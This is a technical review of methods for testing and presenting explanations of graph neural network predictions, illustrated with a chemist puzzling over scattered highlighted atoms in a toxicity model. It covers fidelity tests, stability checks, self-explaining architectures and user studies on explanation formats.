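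The altered copies are also easier to rank than the output of real explainers, which may highlight something unrelated to the true pattern. Small explanations need many random draws. The nitro group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only two edges, so 81% of draws would remove neither. The researchers used 50 draws. The gentler removal test can still miss group A when B is enough on its own, and it has no effect on isolated nodes. The chemist could apply the same idea to nodes by altering the features of each marked atom with a small probability and leaving its bonds unchanged.

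### Scoring explanations by how well they generalise

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* takes a different approach. If an explanation has found what really causes the label, a network that relies on it should also do well on unfamiliar graphs. The paper therefore trains a new network with a penalty on its gradients at all nodes outside the explanation, which discourages it from using them. It then compares this guided network with an ordinary one on graphs that differ from the training data:

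$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $P$ is the balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs, and EGS stands for Explanation-Generalization Score.

The researchers used two synthetic data sets, with planted triangles and pentagons, and two sets of molecules. They divided each set into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained models on one quarter and tested them on the others. They did this for four types of GNN, with eight explainers, the true patterns and an unguided baseline, and trained 11,200 models in total.

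In the main results, which used a graph attention network, guidance by the true patterns improved accuracy by 0.01% to 10.58%. On mutagenic molecules, most explainers also had positive scores, though well below those of the true patterns. Gradient times input lowered accuracy in two of the four quarters.

The gains may be somewhat inflated because the paper reports only the best result from the other three quarters. The largest of three noisy differences tends to be positive even if guidance has no effect. The benefit also depended on the network. For molecules labelled by fluorine and a carbonyl group, guiding a graph isomorphism network with the true pattern lowered its accuracy in two quarters.

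The main difficulty with scattered highlights is that the method first reduces an explainer's output to its most common connected subgraph, with at least two nodes for molecules and three for synthetic graphs, so isolated highlights can't contribute. On the triangle data, this step left many explainers with only a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in the graphs. Every node was therefore marked as important, the guided network was no different from the ordinary one, and these explainers scored zero.

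The score also doesn't measure what the original network used. If that network had learned a coincidence, such as the irrelevant carbonyl carbon that McCloskey and colleagues found, a faithful explanation would highlight it and probably get a low score. A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules toxic may prefer such a score, but someone looking for faults in the network would not.

### Whether the explanation stays the same

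Another check is to repeat the explanation and see what changes. The simplest way is to rerun the explainer on the same network and graph with a new random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Any change in the map then comes from the explainer. Plain gradients give the same map every time, but GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so its map may differ between runs. An isolated atom highlighted in only two of ten runs is a poor basis for redesigning a molecule.

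Some agreement between runs will occur by chance. Two random selections of three atoms in aspirin have at least one in common 58% of the time, so one shared atom means little.

The chemist can also retrain the network with a new seed and run the explainer on the same molecule again. If the highlights differ, the chemist should be cautious about drawing conclusions about chemistry from either map, though the difference isn't necessarily due to a fault in the explainer.

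A third version changes the graph slightly, such as by adding a methyl group far from the marked atoms. Researchers found in 2024 that small changes to a graph can alter its explanation while the prediction stays the same. Sometimes the network has switched to other evidence, so a removal test on both versions of the graph is worth running before attributing the different explanation to a fault in the explainer.

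Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested the stability of GNNExplainer on graphs of 300 nodes. One class was Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges connect nodes at random. The other was Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow one node at a time. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, so a few large hubs develop. The classes differ in their overall structure, and there may be no local pattern for an explainer to highlight.

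The study therefore looked at the importance of four node features rather than at highlighted nodes. The features were a node's degree, the average degree of its neighbours, how often its neighbours are linked to each other (clustering), and its core number, which measures how deep it lies in a densely connected part of the graph. The researchers trained three types of GNN with one to four layers, and all of them classified the graphs perfectly.

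The importance of the features nevertheless changed with the type of neural network, the number of layers, the size of the internal representation and the random seed. Only clustering was consistently unimportant. The results were also unstable in a second task, where all of the neural networks were again perfectly accurate. In this task, they distinguished three kinds of randomly rewired copies of real networks, such as the internet and US airports.

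The new seed changed the starting points of both the GNN and the explainer, and Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either or both could be responsible for the instability. Rerunning GNNExplainer on one fixed GNN would have shown whether the explainer was unstable on its own.

They also fault GNNExplainer for often not ranking degree as the most important feature, since degrees are the main difference between the two classes. But their networks average over all nodes before classifying, and both classes have the same average degree by design. The average degree of a node's neighbours does differ between the classes, because hubs are neighbours of many nodes. That feature could therefore be easier for a network to use, and an explanation that ranks it above degree could be faithful. The instability is a more serious problem than the disagreement with theory, which again concerns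 plausibility.

### Choosing a test for the question

The removal and keep tests can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite order. Suppose a molecule contains two toxic groups of two atoms each, and either complete group is enough for the network to predict "toxic". A scattered explanation marks one atom from each group. Removing these atoms breaks both groups, so the network no longer predicts "toxic" ($\text{Fid}_+ = 1$), but keeping only these atoms leaves no complete group, so the prediction is lost again ($\text{Fid}_- = 1$). A connected explanation marks both atoms of one group. Removing them leaves the other group intact, so the prediction doesn't change ($\text{Fid}_+ = 0$), and keeping only them also preserves it ($\text{Fid}_- = 0$). The scattered explanation therefore scores better on the removal test, and the connected one scores better on the keep test.

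*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that tests can conflict like this without any of them being wrong. Marking a set of atoms can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these meanings should depend on how the explanation will be used. A chemist who wants to make the molecule harmless needs atoms whose removal changes the prediction, so the scattered pair is more useful. A chemist who wants to recognise other molecules that the network will classify as toxic needs a pattern that is enough for that prediction, so the connected pair is more useful.

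The paper compares eight criteria, some of which test the scores themselves. For example, if two groups of atoms have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, removing both should lower the output by 0.5. No scores can pass this test perfectly when either of two groups, A or B, is enough to maintain the output. Removing only one of them has no effect, so each should score 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1.

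| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the prediction depend on the highlighted part? | Removal |
| Is the highlighted part enough for the prediction? | Keep |
| Do the scores predict how much the output changes? | Comparison of summed scores with the actual change |
| Do the highlighted edges carry information that a retrained network can't find elsewhere? | GInX-Eval |
| Does relying on the highlighted pattern help a new network with unfamiliar graphs? | Explanation-Generalization Score |
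| Do the highlights depend on chance in the explainer? | New seeds with the same network |

The chemist can answer the first question for three stray atoms without cutting any bonds. Replacing a chlorine with a methyl group, for instance, gives a valid molecule in which every atom in the graph has as many neighbours as before. Replacing each marked atom in this way or leaving it unchanged gives eight versions of the molecule, including the original. If the prediction changes only when all three atoms are replaced, any one of them is enough to sustain it. If replacing any single atom changes the prediction, the prediction requires all three. The chemist should also make similar replacements at three unmarked atoms, because if those change the prediction just as much, the marked atoms matter no more than the unmarked ones.

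## Using graph neural networks that produce their own explanations

All the explainers so far describe an already trained network, and they may describe it wrongly. A self-explaining GNN outputs an explanation with its prediction. The chemist could train one on the toxicity data and see which atoms it selected.

### How a self-explaining GNN works

Most of these networks have two parts. An extractor gives each node or edge a weight between 0 and 1, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted graph. In the common design that Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, a GNN first computes features $h_i$ for every node of the full graph. A small neural network then turns the features of an edge's two end nodes into a weight:

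$$m_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{MLP}([h_i;\,h_j])\bigr)$$

Here MLP is the small network, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The GNN then passes messages through the graph again, multiplying each by the weight of its edge, and the classifier makes its prediction from the result. PGExplainer scores edges in much the same way, but for a network that is already trained, whereas here the extractor and classifier learn together.

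If accuracy were the only goal, the extractor could give every edge a weight of 1. Training therefore adds a penalty for size. In SMGNN, one of the simplest of these networks, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} m_{ij}$$

The first term is small when the prediction $\hat{y}$ matches the label $y$, the second is the average edge weight, and $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. Another network, GSAT, instead penalises edge weights that differ from a preset value. Neither penalty depends on where the edges are, so neither favours a connected explanation. A version that weights nodes instead of edges can highlight isolated nodes.

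The case for this design is that the explanation is part of the computation. An edge with a weight of 0 can't carry a message to the classifier, so no separate explainer has to estimate whether it mattered. The keep test is also fairer than usual, because the network was trained on cut-down graphs.

In practice, though, few weights are exactly 0. GAT, a network with edge weights but no size penalty, had an average weight of 0.89 on a set of mutagenic molecules. Its classifier therefore received most of each molecule, even if a picture highlighted only a few bonds. CAL, which is designed to separate causes from coincidences, even uses the full graph for its final prediction.

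### What the training rewards

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* shows that the explanation with the lowest possible loss is the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the full graph, assuming that the network is always right and every weight is at one of its two extremes. The paper calls this subgraph a trivial explanation and compares it with two stricter kinds of explanation.

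A classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge will output "yes" for a triangle of three connected nodes. Any single edge of the triangle, with its two end nodes, is a trivial explanation of that output.

A prime-implicant explanation must guarantee the prediction no matter which other parts of the graph are added back, and it must contain nothing unnecessary for that guarantee. Suppose a second classifier outputs yes if every node has an edge. On the triangle, one edge is still a trivial explanation, because both nodes in that subgraph have an edge. But adding back the third node without its edges changes the output to no. The prime-implicant explanation therefore needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

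A faithful explanation must contain everything responsible for the prediction. For the first classifier, this means all three edges of the triangle, since the answer stays yes as long as any edge remains. The paper combines sufficiency and necessity so that an explanation scores zero if it fails on either. A single edge is sufficient here but not necessary, so its faithfulness is zero.

Trivial and prime-implicant explanations are the same when the network predicts yes because a pattern is present. If the question is whether a molecule contains a nitro group, the nitro group is both kinds of explanation, because adding other atoms can't make it disappear. Many of the tasks researchers use self-explaining GNNs for are of this kind. If the molecule has two nitro groups, however, the extractor needs to show only one.

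A negative prediction is harder to explain. Any single atom is a smallest subgraph without a nitro group, so a self-explaining GNN may highlight one isolated atom in a harmless molecule, and the choice of atom is arbitrary. The paper gives a similar example with three nodes, only two of which are joined. The second classifier gives a negative prediction because the third node has no edge. Any of the three nodes is a valid trivial explanation, although a reader would expect the third to be highlighted.

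Whether a few scattered nodes are enough depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Suppose a network predicts whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and a graph has ten blue and eight red. One blue node alone produces the answer "blue", but it doesn't show how much evidence there was. To guarantee that answer whichever of the graph's other nodes are included, an explanation needs nine blue nodes, which may be anywhere in the graph.

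The stricter explanations can grow with the graph. An explanation that covers every node of a large graph needs many edges. A faithful explanation has to overlap with every prime-implicant explanation, so it tends to be larger when there are more ways to reach the same prediction. For the classifier that checks for at least one edge, the faithful explanation is the whole graph. Finding such explanations is also impractical because it requires checking the network's output on every possible subgraph, and a molecule of 25 atoms has about 33 million subsets of atoms.

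### Giving counts their own channel

A rule such as "more blue nodes than red" is easy to state but hard to show as a subgraph. To address this, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes a dual-channel GNN, which combines a self-explaining GNN with a simple linear model. The linear model receives only the sum of all node features, so it can count nodes of each kind but can't locate them in the graph. A small third network learns whether to use one channel or both.

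The researchers tested this on graphs where the label depended on the more common colour, on a pattern of connections, or on having both a cycle and at least two red nodes. The dual-channel networks learned to use the linear model for the first task, the self-explaining GNN for the second, and both for the third. Switching off either channel on the third task cut accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%. The linear model's weights also revealed the rules. For example, it responded when the graph had at least two red nodes, so the other channel could mark the cycle.

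On real data, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that of the plain self-explaining networks. Results varied more on unfamiliar graphs. For the task with cycles and red nodes, SMGNN's accuracy rose from 55% to 93% on one set of unfamiliar graphs and from 75% to 98% on another. But for the task that depended only on connections, its accuracy fell from 62% to 43% on one set.

This could also explain the chemist's three stray atoms. If all three are chlorines, the network may have learned that molecules with many chlorines tend to be toxic, wherever the chlorines are. "This molecule has three chlorine atoms" would then be a better explanation than a map of highlighted atoms.

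### Explanations that only encode the answer

The extractor processes the whole graph before it chooses what to highlight, so its choice can encode the answer for the classifier. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes in which the label again depends on the more common colour. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are not connected to any other node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node if not. The classifier then only has to learn which label goes with each of these two highlighted nodes.

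This network always predicts the right label, and its explanations are as small as possible. But the explanations are useless, because the green and violet nodes are in every graph and have nothing to do with the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular self-explaining GNNs, including GSAT and SMGNN, can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations like these.

The usual tests can miss the problem. For example, the network might highlight the green node in a graph with a red majority. Keeping only that node leaves no red or blue nodes to count, so the extractor treats the graph as a tie and picks green again. The prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes the test. Removing the green node instead leaves the extractor with nothing to signal with, so the classifier can only guess and the explanation passes the removal test too. Changing the red and blue nodes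 while leaving the green node in place exposes the problem, because the prediction changes even though the highlighted node is still there.

To measure how often tests miss such explanations, the researchers trained networks to highlight irrelevant nodes, such as the background of a digit or the punctuation in a film review. Most of these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The table shows the share of useless explanations that each test rejected, across three types of network. The robust keep test, by Zheng and colleagues, leaves most of the other edges in place.

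| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Mutagenic molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Removal | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust keep | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| New test (EST) | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

EST checks whether the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph is changed in many ways. It did best in every column, but on two of the four data sets it still missed around half of the useless explanations.

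These networks were designed to be extreme cases. Azzolin and colleagues report that such explanations can also arise in ordinary training, for instance when a setting forces the explanation to be the wrong size. It is unclear how common this is in practice.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations both in self-explaining GNNs and in the ways of measuring their faithfulness. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn typical patterns for a whole class. They masked the patterns that each network weighted most heavily and concluded that these patterns were not faithful explanations of the classes.

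### Running the network on its own explanation

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that when a network receives only its own explanation as input, it often selects different edges. They call this self-inconsistency. One might expect the network to select the same edges if the explanation contains everything it needs. On data with known patterns, the edges that changed were mainly outside the pattern.

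Message passing causes this. If the extractor gives the bond between aspirin's carboxyl group and the ring a weight of 0.1, little information from the ring reaches the carboxyl carbon on the second run. The carbon's features therefore change, and the weights of its other bonds may change too.

This doesn't explain why some edges keep their weights. Tai, Liu and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to recognise certain edges as important or unimportant from stable features, while the weights of the remaining edges depend mostly on their surroundings. In support, they found that an edge's weight tended to change more when the weights of neighbouring edges changed more. With a very strong size penalty, even the weights of important edges became unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and doesn't prove their account.

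Their remedy, self-denoising, lowers the weights of unstable edges. If an edge has weight $m^{(1)}$ on the first run and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its new weight is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\Bigl(0,\;\bigl(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\bigr)\,m^{(1)}\Bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a new weight of 0.4, while one that stays at 0.7 keeps its weight and now ranks higher.

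A more thorough remedy is to train the network to give consistent explanations. In their earlier paper, Tai, Zhong and colleagues first train the network as usual, then freeze the part that computes node features and train the rest further with a penalty on the difference between the two explanations. If the explanations match exactly, the classifier receives the same weighted graph both times, so the prediction must pass the keep test.

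The table compares the two remedies by AUC, here in per cent and for edges inside and outside the known pattern.

| Network and data | Original | Self-denoising | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, benzene rings | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| SMGNN, benzene rings | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| GSAT, benzene rings | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| GAT, mutagenic molecules | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| GSAT, mutagenic molecules | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

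Self-denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of network and data set in the main experiment, by up to 3.9 points, and added only 4–6% to the computing time. Many of the gains were below one point, partly because the original scores were already high.

AUC measures agreement with a known pattern, so these gains show better plausibility. The results on faithfulness were mixed. For GAT on the mutagenic molecules, the share of predictions that changed in the keep test rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai, Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to the unfamiliar weights. But the classifier used the original weights to make its prediction, so an edge that looks unimportant after the correction may still have influenced the result. The corrected map therefore describes the original prediction less directly, which loses some of the advantage of a self-explaining network.

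Consistency training failed on GAT with the mutagenic molecules because the average edge weight rose to 99.99%, so the network became consistent by selecting almost the whole molecule. With an added size penalty, the average fell to about 10% and the AUC rose to 98.3. An explanation that only encodes the answer can also be consistent. In the coloured graphs, for example, the network would select the green node again if it were given only that node.

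Self-explaining networks can also give different explanations when they are trained with different random seeds, as Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. They attribute this to a penalty on explanation size that is too weak to exclude edges the network doesn't need. Combining explanations from several networks helps, but using five takes about five times as much computing. Strengthening the penalty is risky because it can push the network towards explanations that merely encode the answer.

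*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that feeding a network's explanations back into it several times made its predictions more accurate, especially when the training data contained strong misleading correlations.

### B-cos GNNs

The B-cos GNNs of Groß and colleagues have no extractor. Instead, the network is built so that its output is a sum of contributions from the input features. The building block is a unit that responds strongly only when its input points in the same direction as its weights. For an input $x$ and weights $\hat{w}$ scaled to length 1, its output is

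$$\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\cos(x,\hat{w})\bigr) = |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^\top x$$

where $\cos(x,\hat{w})$ is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and sgn keeps the sign. With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary linear unit. Larger values of $B$ weaken the response to inputs that point elsewhere. Take weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The input (3, 4) points in the same direction and gives 5 for any $B$. The input (5, 0) is just as long but gives 3 with $B = 1$ and only 1.8 with $B = 2$.

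The right-hand side of the formula is linear once the cosine is known. For the input (3, 4), the first feature contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2, which add up to 5. If nodes combine messages by adding them and the network has no constant terms, the same holds for the whole network:

$$\hat{y} = W(X, A)\,x$$

Here $x$ lists the features of all nodes, and the matrix $W$ depends on the node features $X$ and the connections $A$. Each node's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their entries in $W$, and the node scores sum exactly to the output. As with gradient times input, a feature of 0 contributes 0. For images of digits, the researchers therefore added a second brightness feature that is high where the image is dark.

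ReLU networks without constant terms can be written in the same form, so the exact sum isn't unique to B-cos networks. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos networks differ in what their weights mean, because training pushes the weights to align with the patterns that matter.

The exact sum also doesn't predict what happens when a feature changes, because $W$ changes too. In the example with $B = 2$, setting the second feature to 0 lowers the output by 3.92, from 5 to 1.08, although that feature contributed only 3.2. Someone who wants to know the effect of replacing an atom still has to replace it and run the network again.

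The next table uses F1 scores to show how much accuracy the B-cos version loses compared with the ordinary network. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The ordinary network is a graph isomorphism network, and the B-cos version uses $B = 2$.

| Data set | Ordinary | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
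| Molecules tested against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Patterns in random graphs (node labels) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The losses of 0.08 and 0.06 are on the two sets of real molecules, which are closest to the chemist's task. The gain on digits may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere gives the ordinary network a score of about 0.90.

The explanations matched known patterns much better than those of the other methods. The table adds GSAT, B-cos and the digits to the earlier overlap scores for GNNExplainer and integrated gradients.

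| Method | House or ring | Halogens on a benzene ring | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, compared with roughly 300 milliseconds for GNNExplainer and 60 to 80 for integrated gradients. Raising $B$ to 3 made the ranking of pattern nodes nearly perfect but slightly reduced accuracy on real molecules.

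The comparison has limits. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients explained the ordinary network, so part of the difference may come from the B-cos network relying more fully on the pattern. Groß and colleagues also couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on some data sets. Most importantly for the chemist, they tested the explanations only on data where B-cos lost no accuracy, because the real molecules on which it did lose accuracy have no known pattern.

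### When such a network is worth adopting

A self-explaining GNN is most useful to someone who is training a new network anyway, needs many explanations, and expects the label to depend on the presence of a pattern. It can't replace an explainer for a network already in use, because the new network may rely on different evidence. Training an ordinary GNN on the same data first would show the chemist how much accuracy the self-explaining one loses. If the evidence may be a count of atoms, the dual-channel design is a better choice. B-cos suits a chemist who wants scores for individual atoms and can accept some loss of accuracy, but it gives no scores for bonds.

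The explanations still need checking. For a network with an extractor, the average weight shows how much of the molecule reached the classifier, and a second run on the explanation shows which edges are unstable. As with any explainer, it also helps to retrain with new seeds and to use more than one fidelity test. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measures aren't interchangeable.

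If a network with an extractor selects the three stray atoms, the chemist's most informative check is to leave those atoms alone and replace other parts of the molecule in many different ways that keep it chemically valid. If the prediction often switches to "harmless", the three atoms aren't enough to explain it, and the network is using information from atoms it didn't highlight.

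## Showing the explanation to the people who must use it

The chemist who ran the explainer knows which method produced the scores, what cut-off was used and how the removal test turned out, but the colleagues who will redesign the compound know only what the chemist shows them. The same scores can look like three separate clues or one coherent argument, depending on how the chemist presents them.

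### Four ways to present the same scores

The molecule 4-chloroacetanilide has 11 non-hydrogen atoms. Its benzene ring has a chlorine at one end and an amide group (a nitrogen, a carbon and an oxygen) at the other, with a methyl carbon attached to the amide. Suppose a network labels this molecule toxic and an explainer gives the chlorine a score of 0.41, the amide oxygen 0.30, the amide nitrogen 0.12 and the amide carbon 0.03. The six ring carbons score between 0.07 and 0.11 each, for a total of 0.50.

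The top three atoms are all isolated, because the oxygen and the nitrogen are bonded to the carbon between them but not to each other.

| Format | What the reader sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn subgraph | Three separate marks | The nitrogen (0.12) only just beat a ring carbon (0.11) |
| Ranked list | Chlorine 0.41, oxygen 0.30, nitrogen 0.12 | Which atoms share a bond |
| Named parts | A chlorine and an amide group | The amide carbon scored almost nothing |
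| Written account | A sentence about the chlorine and the amide | Gaps, margins and scores, unless the writer includes them |

Of the four, only a drawing shows at a glance that the marked atoms are apart. Shading each atom by its score would also show how close the nitrogen came to falling below the cutoff. Drawings work less well for large graphs. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *GNNXEMPLAR* that a target can have hundreds or thousands of nodes within two edges, too many to take in. They make an exception for small graphs such as molecules, where functional groups are compact enough to interpret.

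A ranked list shows the gaps between importance scores, but it would look much the same whether three highlighted atoms were bonded together or scattered. Adding a column that counts each atom's highlighted neighbours would fix this.

Naming the parts can show that atoms which look isolated in the drawing belong together. Here, a chemist would recognise the oxygen and nitrogen as part of one amide group. But someone has to decide how to combine the atom scores. Adding them favours large groups, so the ring comes first (0.50), then the amide (0.45) and the chlorine (0.41). Averaging them favours small groups and reverses the order to chlorine (0.41), amide (0.15) and ring (0.08).

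A written account can express things that no highlighted subgraph can, such as a rule that molecules with many chlorines tend to be toxic wherever the chlorines are. However, it also connects features that are scored separately. For example, "The chlorine and the amide group together make the molecule toxic" implies that the two act jointly, but a list of atom scores contains no evidence of that.

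### What to print beside the picture

A short caption can supply most of what a drawing leaves out. With made-up results, the one for this molecule might read:

> The highlighted atoms are the 3 that GNNExplainer, using a node mask, scored highest out of 11. The third scored 0.12 and the fourth 0.11. No two of the highlighted atoms are bonded to each other, which would also be true of three random atoms 48% of the time. In ten reruns, chlorine was in the top three 10 times, oxygen 9 times and nitrogen 4 times, compared with about 3 times expected by chance. The predicted probability of "toxic" fell from 0.90 to 0.35 when the three highlighted atoms were replaced, and to 0.80 on average when three others were replaced.

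A reader can learn from this that the scattered arrangement means little, the nitrogen may be noise, and the network depends on at least some of the marked atoms.

The comparison with other atoms matters as much as the test result. In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) removed the highlighted nodes from several graphs and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. On WikiCS, a network of linked Wikipedia articles, removing the nodes that GNNExplainer had highlighted lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, but removing equally many random nodes lowered it by the same amount. The explanations contained 1,931 nodes on average, so removing almost any selection of that size would have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

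A fidelity score should also come with the name of the test that produced it, because Wu and colleagues found that the keep test can give a less informative piece of the graph a higher score than the true pattern.

### Surveys that compare text with drawings

Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people which explanations they preferred. Their method explains a whole class of nodes at once. It picks representative nodes from the class and has a language model write a short program that recognises similar nodes. The language model revises the program where its output differs from the GNN's, then translates the program into plain English.

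Each participant answered five questions, choosing each time between a written rule and one or more drawn subgraphs for the same class. The researchers left node features out of the written rules because a drawing can't show a list of 128 numbers, so including them would have given the text more information than the drawings.

| Question | Preferred text | Preferred subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (citation network) | 43 | 17 |
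| 2 (question-and-answer site) | 41 | 19 |
| 3 (question-and-answer site) | 36 | 24 |
| 4 (planted houses) | 42 | 18 |
| 5 (planted houses) | 38 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The preference was weakest, and not statistically significant, for question 3. The researchers used a small, simple drawing for that question to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit.

They report p < 0.0001 for the total, but this treats the 300 answers as independent. Each person gave five answers, and a person who likes text will tend to choose it every time. Their appendix acknowledges this problem, and also gives the number of comparisons as 275 instead of 300. Counting people instead of answers avoids the problem. More often than not, 45 people chose text and 15 chose the subgraph, which gives p = 0.0001. Even if each person's five answers counted as only one, a split of 40 to 20 would have a p-value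 of about 0.007. The preference for text is therefore real among these participants.

This result may not extend to the chemist's colleagues. All the participants had a computing or engineering background and knew some machine learning, whereas chemists read molecular drawings every day. The instructions also asked participants to consider whether an explanation would apply to every node in the class. This criterion favours a general rule over a drawing of particular nodes, and it would matter less for a single molecule.

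Cedro and Martens surveyed 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each saw three explanations for basketball players' salaries and three for film ratings. Each set of three included a GNNExplainer drawing with feature scores, a story that the language model GPT-4o had written from the same output, and a combination of the two. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

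| Quality | Drawing | Story | Both | Story significantly above drawing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Increases trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | No |
| Gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | No |
| Gives confidence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | No |
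| Likely to use | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | No |

The combination scored significantly higher than the drawing on all eight. With only 20 people, the rise in trust from the story alone could be real but too small for the survey to detect. The survey also can't separate the effect of words from the effect of a story, because Cedro and Martens didn't ask participants to rate a plain description, which lists the important features and neighbours with their scores. They consider such a description less valuable than a story.

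Baghershahi and colleagues used the same eight qualities to compare GNNExplainer with their own method, GSPELL. GSPELL converts the GNN's internal features into input for a language model, which then judges whether each neighbour supports the prediction. The raters were the paper's own authors, one for a citation network and four for Amazon products. For ten classification tasks, they rated one explanation from each method without being told which was which. On the citation network, GSPELL scored higher than GNNExplainer for trust (3.1 against 2.7) but lower for insight (3.1 against 3.3). On the Amazon products, it scored lower for trust (3.05 against 3.30) but higher for insight (3.25 against 2.95).

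These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of the ratings, which were about 1 to 1.5. The raters also appear to have seen only the original texts of the selected nodes, listed in order of node number. If so, they compared two selections of nodes, and the study provides no evidence about whether a written explanation helps.

### Preference and trust do not show understanding

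All three surveys recorded what people liked or how much they trusted an explanation. None asked participants to predict what the network would do, or mixed in wrong explanations to see whether anyone noticed.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) came closer with an experiment on images that controlled how faithful and how plausible each explanation was. The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. In one task, the model distinguished two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which doctors can do and most students can't. In another, it distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do, so that they were the experts. In a third, both groups learned to tell two butterfly species apart.

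For each image, participants saw a highlighted region and a score from 0 to 1 for the explanation's faithfulness. The researchers made up both. The region was either the right part of the image or an irrelevant part, and the score was either very high or very low (such as 0.95 or 0.05). Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much their average answer rose when one property changed and the other stayed the same.

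| Participants | Plausible region, high score | Plausible region, low score | High score, plausible region | High score, implausible region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

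Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on faithfulness. The evidence is strong for experts, since plausibility had a significant effect in every comparison, but weak for laypeople, since only one of their four faithfulness comparisons was significant (the 0.80). The paper gives the significance threshold, corrected for 36 tests, as 0.0001. It should be about 0.0014, which also fits the results the paper marks as significant.

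Experts are right to care about plausibility when an explanation is faithful. If a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor should reject the model. But an unfaithful explanation doesn't show what the model relied on, so a plausible region shouldn't count in the model's favour. The doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the region was plausible, even though the low score was right beside it. One doctor wrote that the heat map mattered more than any of the scores.

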